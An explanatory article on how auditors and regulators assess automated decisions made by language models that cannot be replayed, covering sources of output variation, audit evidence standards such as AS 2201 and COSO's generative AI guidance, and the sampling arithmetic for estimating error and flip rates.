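# How auditors and regulators judge automated decisions that cannot be replayed

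## What does it mean that a decision cannot be replayed?

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes, or prepares so fully that a person only has to sign it. Lenders, employers, trading firms and public agencies make such decisions in large numbers, and auditors and regulators have to judge whether they came from a sound process. An obvious check is to replay a decision, which means running it again under stated conditions and comparing the result with the retained record. For many current systems, the result doesn't match the record, or nobody can carry out the check.

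Suppose a small bakery applies for a loan. The bank gives the bakery's accounts and credit file, along with the bank's lending policy, to a large language model, a program that learned from a large amount of text and writes its answers piece by piece. The model returns "approve". The next day a clerk submits the same application and the model returns "refuse". The example is invented, but banks have extended their use of AI to credit underwriting, according to Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes tools that score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often at banks that have not updated their own rules.

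An automated system can reverse its verdict when it receives the same request again. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) sent 70 requests about medical device documents to fourteen commercial deployments (each a model reached through one particular service). Each request was sent five times a day on two days. Twelve of the fourteen deployments changed their verdict on at least one request. For the same requirement and document, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" in one run, "Not satisfied" in the next, and "Cannot determine" in the other three runs that day. Most verdicts stayed the same, even at the least stable deployment, where 18 of the 70 changed within a day. Suzuki works for a company that built a repeatable alternative, so the results should be read with some care, though the paper's supplementary material includes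 every response.

### Where the variation comes from

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software is designed to draw one at random. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the most likely fragment, and at temperature zero the software always picks that fragment. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested how much a lower temperature improves consistency when models grade answers. It measured the flip rate, the share of repeat runs on one case whose decision differs from the most common decision. Lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

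Those are old models, and customers can no longer choose a temperature of zero with many newer ones. Eight of Suzuki's fourteen deployments rejected that setting, and four from Google accepted it but ignored it. A bank that runs a model on its own machines can still remove this cause by setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws.

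At temperature zero, most of the remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives a real example in which the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 differs in its last binary digits depending on the order.

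The order changes because of other customers. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and that the graphics chips split up their additions differently for batches of different sizes. The bakery's answer can therefore depend on how many strangers sent requests at the same moment. The numerical differences are tiny, but when two fragments are almost tied, they determine which one the software picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that fragment. Willison (2025) quotes a 2025 paper in which the company Thinking Machines Lab identified varying server load as the main reason for non-repeatable output. In the company's test, one large model at temperature zero gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests (cited in Khatchadourian and Franco, *LLM Output Drift*, 2025).

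Engineers can remove this cause too, by using batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Serving software has begun to adopt them, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). Suzuki switched them on and off on a single server while eight senders submitted requests at once. All 350 outputs were identical with the routines on, but with them off, the text varied on 58 of 70 requests and the verdict on five. The repeatable mode took 18% longer. It also works only while the model, the software and the type of chip stay fixed, and *DiFR* (2025) points out that real deployments often don't meet this condition. When Suzuki moved the same system to another type of graphics chip, 30 of 650 verdicts changed on identical prompts.

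A third cause is that the model may change without notice. On every request, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave Suzuki the same verdict in all five runs of each day, but on one or two requests the verdict differed between the first day and the second, although the model's name had not changed. Suzuki measured from outside and could not tell whether an update was responsible, and a bank would be in the same position. Recording the name is also a weak safeguard when it is an alias for the newest version. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) called "jev-latest" in its main runs and recorded the version only in a separate stability study on the same day. Faults can have the same effect as updates. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that an error in its sampling software had produced random anomalies at particular batch sizes, and Khatchadourian and Franco use the incident to argue for tighter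 controls.

A bank can archive a model if it holds its own copy, but its access to a rented model depends on the contract, and providers retire hosted models on a few months' notice. EU rules require makers of medical devices to keep technical documentation for at least ten years, so their records will usually remain available longer than the model.

Inputs can also change. Overnight, the bakery's credit file may gain a late payment, or the bank's search software may pull a different page of the lending policy. The bank can easily address this by storing exactly what the model received. A different answer is not a defect when the file has changed, since a system that ignored the late payment would be worse. The effects of timing are harder to determine. *From Accuracy to Auditability* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes fraud detectors that keep a running memory of each account and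 update it with every transfer. If two transfers microseconds apart arrive in the opposite order, the resulting memory is different. A queue sorted by timestamp prevents this but slows the system down. Nobody has yet published a measurement of how much the order of arrival matters in live use.

The last cause is that the decision changes the situation it was about. Engineering cannot solve this, because the bank can rerun the calculation on stored data but not the events that followed. If the bank approves the loan, the bakery buys an oven and takes on debt, so an identical application next month would come from a business in a different financial position. If the bank refuses, it never learns whether the bakery would have repaid. Similarly, a large order on a stock exchange changes the price of the next order.

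### What a reviewer may be asking for

"Reproducible" covers several different demands, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

The strictest demand is that the same input produce the same output again. Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, write that a bank using language models for credit "must demonstrate to regulators that identical customer profiles produce identical decisions". The official phrases they cite are softer and do not mention identical output. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, asks for "consistent and traceable decision-making", and the US derivatives regulator asks for "proper documentation of AI system outcomes". Suzuki, who would have strong commercial reasons to welcome a rule requiring identical output, writes that regulations and guidance do not contain one. The only reference to identical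 outputs Suzuki found is in a consultation draft on drug manufacturing in the EU.

Replay confirms that the stored record is what the recorded system produces, and after a change it lets the bank list every decision that would now come out differently. But it doesn't show that a decision was right. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three language models asked to pick out significant genes gave nearly the same answer on every run, yet some of those stable answers had no gene in common with the statistical reference. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that screen job applicants. One of them, Laya, returned exactly the same scores every time, so it would pass any replay test. Yet when the researchers changed only the name on a CV, between 16% and 24% of the shortlisted candidates lost their place, depending on the kind of name.

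A reviewer may instead want a reconstruction, which is a faithful account of what a system did, established from records without running it again. For the bakery, this would require the file as the model received it, the policy passages, the model version and settings, the answer, and the name of whoever signed. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) call the question of identical outputs "the wrong starting point". Writing about software development, they propose to set the conditions for acceptance before the model runs, let the runs vary, and keep enough information to explain why a result passed.

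Their proposal leaves the bakery with a problem, which they partly concede, because two different results may both pass the check. If the check covers only format and policy references, both "approve" and "refuse" could pass. Zhou and colleagues go further and define auditability so that it requires reproducibility. That seems too strong, since a reliable film of a dice throw establishes what the dice showed even though nobody can repeat the throw. Researchers have started to test, with AI agents, whether a complete log can substitute for a replay.

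Reconstructing a decision depends on recording the reasons when it is made, because reasons are less stable than verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 of Suzuki's 70 requests but cited different passages on 23. Conventional credit scoring has the same problem. US lenders must tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, and some use software that estimates, by sampling, which facts affected the score most. Zhou and colleagues ran one such program, KernelSHAP, 30 times per applicant on a fixed model. With the smallest number of samples they tested, the average overlap between the top three reasons was 0.76 on one public dataset and 0.71 on another, where 1 means the same three every time. An exact method, TreeSHAP, scored 1 on both. A lender that regenerates the reasons by sampling a year later may therefore get a different list from the one it gave the applicant.

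The third demand is for similar results over many cases, and a system can meet it while failing individuals. Ul Haq and colleagues scored 572 unchanged CVs seven times each. Scores from GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed closely from run to run, at 0.94 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The fit-or-not-fit label flipped in 5.6% and 1.7% of runs. But the two models' five-place shortlists differed from the usual one by 30% and 18% on average. The overall scores can therefore look steady to an employer even though the outcome for a candidate near the cut-off depends much more on chance. Noise on this scale can also hide a bias of similar size in results over many cases, so the number of cases and repeat runs matters.

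Borderline cases probably account for most of the instability. In the stability study in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, every verdict that changed came from a case where the model's average probability was between 40% and 60%. The study covered only one model on grading tasks, but the result makes sense because small disturbances change a verdict only when the alternatives are nearly equally probable.

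### Evidence and assurance

When reviewers cannot replay a decision, or replaying it would prove little, they rely on other evidence. Process evidence describes how decisions are made and covers design, testing, controls, records and review. For the bank, it might be a report on how the model performed on past applications, or proof that a loan officer looked at every borderline case. Outcome evidence describes how decisions turned out, usually over many cases, such as the share of approved borrowers who repaid.

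Repayment figures leave out the applicants whom the bank turned away, and they arrive years late. Checking procedures alone is also not enough, because a bank can have tidy procedures and still lend badly. Some audits examine both outcomes and procedures. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) does this for 24,000 simulated credit applications, with AI agents acting as credit analyst, risk officer and borrower advocate. Each stage is logged, so auditors can locate a disadvantage in the scoring or the scrutiny as well as in the final approval.

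Financial auditors need what they call "sufficient appropriate evidence." *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, defines sufficiency as the quantity of evidence and appropriateness as its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. Auditors need more evidence when the risk is higher, but more evidence of the same kind cannot make up for poor quality. Ten thousand log entries that the bank's software supplier could have edited may be weaker evidence than forty files that the auditor pulled directly. Logs from March, even if reliable, are not relevant to a model that the bank installed in June.

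The conclusion then comes with a stated level of confidence. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, an auditor of annual accounts seeks reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, that the accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to matter to a reader. A lighter review gives a lower level, called limited assurance. In a review of quarterly accounts, which the PCAOB covers in a separate standard, the reviewer mainly questions management and compares figures, and reports only that they noticed nothing that needed correcting. A reviewer seeking limited assurance at the bakery's bank might compare monthly approval rates and interview the model's owners. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer would also have to open loan files and test the controls.

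These standards were written for auditing company accounts, not for deciding whether one bakery deserved a loan. They matter here because they developed around work that nobody could replay. A loan officer who sees an application a second time remembers the first, and may be in a worse mood. The procedures in *AS 1105* suit such work because they don't require the officer to decide the same case twice. An auditor can inspect records for signs of authorization, or watch staff at work, though being watched may change how they do it. An auditor can also question staff, but the PCAOB does not accept their answers alone as enough to show that a control is effective. In reperformance, the auditor independently carries out a check that staff originally did.

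The model is easier to examine than the officer in one respect, because the bank can have it assess the bakery fifty times in a few minutes without it remembering earlier assessments, as an officer would. If the answers split thirty to twenty, the bank learns that the application was a close call and that a person should have reviewed it.

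## Why could auditors once test an automated control a single time?

Companies protect their accounts with controls, which are checks built into routine work. Suppose a manufacturer pays 80,000 supplier invoices a year. Before each payment, a clerk compares the invoice with the purchase order and delivery note, and holds the payment if the amounts differ by more than 2%. The auditor needs to know whether the clerk did this properly all year, including busy weeks.

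The PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), the US standard for auditing these controls, ranks the auditor's procedures by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance. The FRC, the UK's audit regulator, points out in its own standard that observation tells the auditor only about the moment of watching. Inspecting a few dozen paid invoices for the clerk's initials shows only that she signed them. The auditor can find out whether she checked them correctly by matching the same invoices to the orders again.

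Under *AS 2201*, a control the clerk performs can be effective even if it sometimes fails, because no system of controls gives absolute assurance. But the auditor must still test the control even if the accounts turn out to be correct, because the standard requires direct evidence about the control itself.

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the clerk with a conventional program that contains the 2% rule. The auditor enters two invoices against an order for $10,000, and the program pays the one for $10,150 and holds the one for $10,300. Since the program applies the same rule to every invoice, these two tests also show how it treats the thousands of invoices that the auditor never opens. More tests of the same kind would only repeat the calculation. The auditor would still try other kinds of case, such as a missing delivery note, so "a single time" means once for each kind of case.

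Auditing standards in several countries contain parts of this reasoning. The Australian standard-setter AUASB (2021) lists the consistent application of predefined rules among the benefits of information technology. The FRC refers to "the inherent consistency of IT processing" and concludes that an auditor may not need to test an automated control more extensively, since it should keep working the same way until someone changes the program or its data. For manual controls, the PCAOB tells auditors in *Auditing Standard No. 12* to test whether staff apply them consistently.

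The inference also depends on the program being the same in October as when the auditor tested it in March. Auditors therefore test general controls, which govern who can change programs, who approves the changes and who can edit the data that the programs use. If any programmer could raise the limit from 2% to 20% for an afternoon, the March result would be weak evidence of how the control worked during the rest of the year.

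### What AS 2201 permits

The benchmarking provisions of *AS 2201* let an auditor carry an earlier result, called the baseline, into a later year "without repeating the prior year's specific tests", though they do not use the words "test once". To do so, the auditor must keep testing the general controls over program changes, access and computer operations, find them effective, and verify that the automated control itself has not changed since the baseline. The closest the standard comes to a single test is a walkthrough, which follows one transaction from its origin to the company's books. Depending on the risk, a walkthrough might provide enough evidence in any year that a control works.

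To judge how well benchmarking suits a control, the auditor considers whether the control corresponds to a defined program, whether that program changes often, and whether a reliable report shows when each program was last compiled (turned into the form the computer runs). The tables and files the program uses also matter, because a correctly programmed interest calculation gives wrong answers if someone corrupts the table of rates.

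A baseline also expires, though *AS 2201* sets no fixed interval for renewing it. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) reports that three years is generally considered appropriate. In the UK, the FRC requires auditors who rely on earlier tests of an unchanged control to retest it at least every third year, and does not let them rely on earlier tests for controls over significant risks. An unchanged program can still become unsuitable. In an example from *AS 2201*, a control designed for a file of positive amounts stops being effective when the file starts to include negative amounts.

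According to the PCAOB, the amendments that take effect for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2026 change a paragraph on planning the audit and add one new paragraph at the end of the main text. They do not change the benchmarking provision. *When Confidence Scores Lie* (2026), an article by the automation software vendor Kognitos, incorrectly describes the provision as "expanded" from that date.

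### Which steps fail with a language model

Now suppose the manufacturer uses a language model to do the matching. The model reads the scanned documents and outputs "match" or "no match". The auditor submits the $10,300 invoice, and the model correctly outputs "no match".

The auditor cannot conclude from this that the model will always give that answer for that invoice, because the next run may give the opposite one, especially close to the 2% limit.

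The manufacturer could make the output repeatable by running its own model on fixed software and hardware, but a test of one invoice would still not justify a conclusion about all the others like it. With the conventional program, the auditor knows which invoices count as alike, because the rule refers only to amounts. Even if a language model's instruction mentions 2%, the invoice's layout, wording or scan quality can also affect the answer. COSO, a private US body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, maintains the main framework for internal control. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) describes a tool that found contract clauses accurately in clean files and much less accurately in scanned faxes. In another example, a tool recorded "no discount" when it met unfamiliar wording in a supplier's contract. A repeatable model could make that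 mistake every time, and running the same contract again wouldn't reveal it, so the auditor would need to test different formats and suppliers.

It is also harder to show that nothing has changed. *AS 2201* treats purchased software as especially suitable for benchmarking when the vendor does not let customers modify the code. The manufacturer can't modify a rented language model either, but the vendor can, perhaps without telling anyone, and the manufacturer may have no equivalent of the compilation report. The manufacturer can control the parts it holds, such as the prompt and the documents the model uses, and COSO recommends version histories and approvals for these.

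Read literally, part of the benchmarking provisions could apply to a language model. Their stated reason is that entirely automated controls are generally not subject to breakdowns "due to human failure", which is true of a model working alone. The provisions don't mention chance, presumably because they were written for conventional programs. A company could argue that a frozen model with good change controls meets the conditions. That argument seems weak if the baseline came from only one or two runs, since an unchanged model is only as reliable as it was when the auditor tested it.

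Auditors can't always avoid the problem by checking payments directly. The FRC notes that these checks may not be enough on their own when a company keeps no record of its transactions outside its IT system. If they aren't enough, the auditor has to test the controls. An obvious way to test the model is to sample its decisions from across the year, as the auditor would with the clerk's.

Companies can also redesign the control. KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) suggests more human review where a system's output is uncertain. In one example, a generative AI tool drafts a note to the accounts, an accountant independently verifies the draft, and a manager reviews it as before. The auditor can then test the human checks. But in another example, a tool learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings which differences in royalty statements need investigation, and KPMG treats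 its selection as an automated control. If the tool keeps learning after the auditor's test, the control changes without anyone editing the program.

Another solution is to have AI write the program. KPMG's *AI Assurance, Risk, and Governance* (2026), which summarizes what the firm hears from finance chiefs, reports that early adopters are turning to code-generating tools for this reason. The model might write a different matching program if asked again, but that doesn't matter once the company has reviewed one version and locked it. The auditor tests the locked version, and the old reasoning applies. But the program has to follow rules that someone can write down, and companies often want a language model for the invoices that don't fit the rules. Most of the finance chiefs think AI that carries out controls independently challenges current audit frameworks, and companies still largely keep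 AI out of preparing core financial statements.

### Auditing a figure that has no exact answer

Auditors have long accepted uncertainty when they audit accounting estimates. If customers owe the manufacturer $20 million, its accounts must include an estimate of how much they will never pay. India's *SA 540* (2023) explains that companies make estimates when they cannot directly observe an amount, and that limits in knowledge or data lead to "inherent subjectivity and variation" in the results. Two competent accountants may estimate $0.9 million and $1.1 million without either making a mistake.

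The CAQ's *Auditing Accounting Estimates in the COVID 19 Environment* (2020) sets out three approaches that US auditors can choose from or combine. They can test the company's process, make an independent estimate, or look at what happened after the accounting date, such as which customers paid in January.

To test the process, the auditor judges the method, the data and the assumptions. The PCAOB's *AS 2501* requires the method to comply with the accounting rules and suit the type of account. For the unpaid bills, the auditor would check that the list of debts is complete and ask why the company assumes that 5% will go unpaid when last year's figure was 7%.

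The auditor's independent estimate can be a range. If the evidence supports anything from $0.8 million to $1.3 million, the company's estimate of $1 million is acceptable. If the company had recorded $0.6 million, the auditor would treat the $0.2 million difference from the low end of the range as a misstatement. The range has to come from evidence, because a wide enough range would make any figure acceptable. *Audit Focus*, a PCAOB staff paper on auditing estimates, also describes the risk that auditors may start from the company's number and give too much weight to whatever supports it.

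Some of this carries over to language models. When a model flags payments as suspicious, reasonable reviewers may disagree about the borderline ones, and an auditor can examine the method, data and assumptions behind the flags. Invoice matching is different because it usually has a right answer. The goods either arrived or didn't, so a model that alternates between "match" and "no match" for the same invoice is wrong in some of its runs. There is no range of acceptable values, so the auditor can only accept a rate of error over many invoices. An estimate is also often a single large figure that the auditor can study for days, while the matching model makes 80,000 small decisions.

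### What the audit file must show

Whichever approach they take, auditors must document their work so that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement can understand from the file what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The PCAOB's documentation standard, AS 1215, and its international counterpart, ISA 230, both require this. Neither requires the outside auditor to get the same output from the client's system.

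For the conventional matching program, the file might contain the two test invoices, the results, the program version and the record of changes. A newcomer who doubted the results could enter the invoices again. Repeating a test on a rented language model may be impossible a year later, so the file would also need enough detail to reconstruct each run, the answer the auditor expected, and what the team concluded about each wrong answer. The FRC warns in its guidance on timing that electronic files may later be overwritten, so the team may also have to collect this material during the year.

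A file can pass this test even if the audit it describes was weak. A newcomer might understand from the file that the team tried one invoice on one afternoon, and conclude that this was not enough.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO's February 2026 guidance is not law, but *AS 2201* tells auditors to judge a company's controls by the same recognized framework that its management uses, and gives COSO's as an example. The guidance applies COSO's framework to systems whose output varies. It tells companies to treat the output of generative AI as "claims requiring validation" and, before adopting the technology, to ask whether conventional automation would be more reliable.

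It treats a company as relying on AI when management uses the AI's output as part of the evidence that a financial reporting control works. For example, a company relies on AI if a tool matches accounting entries to supporting documents and a manager approves them after seeing only the tool's output. The company should then document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control.

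COSO calls it non-reliance when an employee repeats the matching on "all or a sample of items" and documents the review, and says that lower expectations for evidence may then apply. This seems too generous when the sample is small, because an employee who rechecks 5% of the matches leaves the company dependent on the tool for the other 95%.

COSO also describes a reconciliation tool that posts entries automatically only if its confidence in a match exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a person. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, a logged record and a sample check afterwards. COSO warns that generative AI can be confidently wrong, so the company has to validate the threshold by finding out how often matches above it are correct.

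COSO asks companies to keep the records they need to understand and validate the output and to "assess output similarity", including prompts, inputs, outputs, sources, versions and any confidence scores. It also wants control activities to be "repeatable", but proposes to achieve this through documentation, without asking for identical answers. The Kognitos article quotes COSO as requiring records "sufficient to reconstruct what the AI acted on", which sounds stricter, but that wording does not appear in COSO's guidance.

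The guidance suggests that the definition of a control failure "may need to evolve". Instead of a single pass or fail, a company might set tolerances for accuracy, bias, data leakage and other qualities. Auditors already accepted that a clerk would sometimes make mistakes, so this is a smaller change than it sounds. But COSO gives no figures for the tolerances, and an error rate alone doesn't show whether the accounts are safe. If the manufacturer's invoices average $5,000, its 80,000 payments come to $400 million. Wrong matches on 0.5% of them, or 400 payments, would affect about $2 million if the errors were spread evenly. But if the model misreads the new invoice format of one large supplier, 400 errors could affect $20 million.

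## How many cases and repeat runs are enough?

If one test of a language model proves little, the auditor has to run many and estimate an error rate. Suppose the manufacturer's invoice-matching model gets 5% of invoices wrong, and the auditor picks 25 invoices at random and checks each recorded answer against the documents. Each answer has a 95% chance of being correct, so about 28% of such audits (0.95 to the 25th power) would find no errors.

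To push that chance down to 5%, the auditor can work backwards. If the error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all correct is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 5%, the result is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 clean cases. When the error rate p is small, the number of clean cases needed is about 3 divided by p.

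| Error rate to exclude | Clean cases at 90% confidence | Clean cases at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

If the model were wrong 5% of the time or more, at most one audit in twenty would find no errors in 59 cases. A model that passes such an audit could still make errors.

Auditors already use this arithmetic for human work. In an example in the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items can take that as evidence that the true rate is below 5%. Two or more deviations may be too many. The example doesn't cover exactly one deviation, but a system with a 5% error rate would produce at most one in 60 items about 19% of the time, which is above the 5% to 10% risk that the standard gives as one an auditor might accept.

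The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits US federal agencies for Congress. Its *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) lets auditors test a control with 45 items if they expect no deviations, which matches the 90% column. The manual generally uses 90% because auditors also get evidence about controls from other tests. Its tables assume more than 5,000 items, but above that the total hardly affects the sample size, so 45 items would be enough for 80,000 invoices or 8 million.

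A test that allows no errors in a small sample will often fail a good system. A system that is wrong only 1% of the time would fail the 45-item test 36% of the time. GAO's table also includes larger samples that allow some errors, up to 158 items with four errors allowed. The same system would fail that test only about 2% of the time.

The auditor has to choose the sample size in advance. GAO tells auditors who find too many deviations not to add items and then use the same table to judge the enlarged sample. Suppose the table allows no errors in 45 items and one in 78, and an auditor who finds one error in the first 45 may test 33 more. A system with a 5% error rate would then pass 14% of the time instead of 10%. A company that may rerun only the invoices its model got wrong has a similar advantage.

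### Variation between cases and between runs

Some invoices are harder for a language model than others, and its answer for the same invoice can change from run to run. Running the same invoice repeatedly measures only the variation between runs.

Suppose the bank submits the bakery's loan application 20 times and gets 18 approvals and 2 refusals. The observed flip rate is 10%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. If the true refusal rate were 32%, the bank would see two or fewer refusals in only about 2.5% of such tests, and if it were 1.2%, two or more would be equally rare. Measuring the rate to within two percentage points would take around 860 runs. Five identical approvals are even weaker evidence, since a model that refuses the bakery 45% of the time will still approve it five times in a row in about one test out of twenty.

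A few runs can also make stable cases look unstable. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for close calls among 310 refund, warranty and claim requests they had written. They had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decide each request four times and kept the 65 that it approved in 25% to 75% of runs. Over 34 further runs, only 24 of the 65 stayed in that range. Chance probably explains much of this. A request that the model refuses nine times out of ten will get a mixed result in 34% of four-run tests, and clear-cut requests greatly outnumber close calls.

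Usually the bank wants to know about all its applicants. If it runs 200 applications five times each, the 1,000 results provide less evidence about them than single runs on 1,000 different applications would, because runs on the same application tend to agree. The correlation r measures this agreement as the share of the total variation that comes from differences between applications. If 30% of applications are always approved, 30% are always refused and the other 40% have an even chance of either on each run, r is 0.6.

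With m runs per case, this correlation multiplies the variance of the average result by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

With five runs per application (m = 5) and a correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same application (r = 0.6), the design effect is 3.4, so the bank's 1,000 runs give as much information as about 294 independent cases. More repeats of the same 200 applications could never raise that number above 200/0.6, or about 333. Running 1,000 different applications once each would take the same computing time and give 1,000 independent cases.

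An r of 0.6 is, if anything, low. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge 250 answers to reasoning questions, ten times each under three sets of instructions. On the subset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, r was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten runs gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent runs. They also used a statistical model that treated the runs as independent to calculate 95% intervals for how often each language model accepted a wrong answer. None of the 42 intervals contained the rate calculated from human labels.

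The correlation can widen or narrow the margin of error, depending on whether the question is about new cases or the ones already tested. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs each, and found a median correlation (r) of 0.744. Treating all the runs as independent made the margin of error about half as wide as it should have been for predicting results on new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for the average result on the same 99 problems. For new cases, the mistake grows with the number of repeats. The *GYROval* paper (2026) calculates that, for its benchmark of cultural values with 225 scenarios and 6,750 runs per model, counting every run separately would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

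Repeat runs are more worthwhile when each new case is expensive. Suppose an expert charges $50 to work out the correct answer for one loan application, and a run costs 50 cents. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* gives the best number of runs per case as √((1 − r)/r × c), where c is the expert's fee divided by the cost of a run. At r = 0.6 this is about eight runs, and each dollar buys roughly 44% more information than it would with one run per case.

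Even many repeat runs will miss an error that occurs every time. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave wrong labels in all twelve responses on four of 30 legal-document questions. The prompt can cause such errors. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out that the effects of a particular pairing of prompt and model stay the same across runs. If the bank's prompt leads the model to misread seasonal income, all 20 runs on the bakery will probably misread it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot that changes whatever varies in live use, so that testers know which factors affect the results before they pay for a large test.

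### How much do decisions vary in practice?

Published figures are hard to compare because researchers count different things. If a model refuses the bakery 10% of the time, the flip rate is about 10%, but two runs will disagree 18% of the time, and ten runs will include at least one disagreement 65% of the time.

Two studies compared pairs of runs and found that individual decisions can change even when the total barely moves. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 choose the better of two fixed answers to each of 500 prompts, at temperature zero and with a fixed model version. Across three runs with the same setup, the total score moved by about one point out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of the outcomes differed between any two runs. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of one answer's author and 49 in favour of the other's, so the changes mostly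 cancelled out. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports two runs in which GPT-5.4 screened the same 1,131 records for a literature review with the same setup. It kept 493 records in one run and 509 in the other, but its decisions differed on 94 records, or 8.3%. Of 316 records that belonged in the review, it kept 29 in only one run.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four models ten times on each comparison, also at temperature zero. The rate of changed verdicts, which seems to be the share of paired runs that disagreed, ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% across the models. For the main model, the rate was about 40% on items where the verdict changed at least once.

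Other researchers counted the cases that changed at least once. *ALLMTS* (2026) covers 50 medical triage scenarios, each run ten times. The predicted urgency changed in 13 of them with the least consistent method, which relied on web search. Exam questions produced less variation. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), 13 models answered 1,273 questions three times. Depending on the model, 92.3% to 100% of questions got the same answer each time. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the grading model's verdict changed at least once in five passes on about 3% of chemistry items, a figure that varied slightly with how the researchers phrased the question. They ran GPT-6 Luna only twice, and its verdicts differed on 11 of 82 items.

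Answers on a graded scale can vary more than two-way choices. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations rated moral responsibility in healthcare on five- or seven-point scales, ten times per condition. The median share of runs that gave the most common rating ranged from 63% to 84% depending on the question, which means flip rates of 16% to 37%. Some two-way choices hardly vary. In one test in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), ten models answered clinical dilemmas repeatedly, and for every model the median case showed no variation.

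Borderline cases again account for much of the difference. In Yorke's unchanged runs, 43.4% of the prompts that a separate run had scored as exact ties changed outcome, compared with about 5% of those at the two widest margins. Outcomes also changed more often on a rerun when the setup asked GPT-4.1 to reason before its verdict (18% to 21%) than when it asked for the verdict alone (2% to 7%). Asking for the verdict alone isn't necessarily better, though, because it more than doubled the share of ties in the main comparison. Because flip rates vary this much, the bank has to measure its own system on its own applications rather than rely on a rate from another study.

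### Rerun the system or sample the log?

Suppose an auditor arrives in March to find out how often the bank wrongly refused businesses last year. Rerunning last year's applications would measure the system the bank has in March. The provider may have withdrawn last year's version, as happened with an older version of Gemini Pro during Ayyagari's study.

The same model can decide differently when its hosting service or the past cases it is shown change. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes one model that gave different verdicts on 22% of 279 cases when it received identical prompts through two hosting services. Twenty-eight cases moved from a definite verdict to "conflicting", and only five moved the other way. Some systems also show the model similar past cases. Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek a refund request along with three past cases. It approved the request in none of six runs when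 those cases were marked as refused, and in all six when the same cases were marked as approved. To repeat a decision, a bank with such a system would have to restore its collection of past cases as it stood on the day of the decision.

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) demonstrates on real credit applications that, in the extreme case, runs of the current version can all agree and still fail to reproduce the historical decision.

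To learn about last year's refusals, the auditor should sample them from the log. Each entry contains the decision the applicant received, including any effect of chance, and an expert can compare it with the application and the lending policy. One decision per applicant is enough for this comparison. But the log alone can't show whether the model would have refused a bakery's application 51% or 99% of the time. If the system has not changed, rerunning the sampled applications repeatedly can show roughly how often it refuses each one.

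The log also has to be complete. GAO tells auditors to check this before they draw a sample, and the PCAOB advises them to use a method that can select items from the whole period under audit. If an auditor cannot test a sampled item by any appropriate method, the PCAOB says the auditor should ordinarily count it as a deviation. So if the bank has lost the inputs for three of the 59 sampled decisions, the sample fails even if the other 56 were correct.

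### What a larger sample cannot settle

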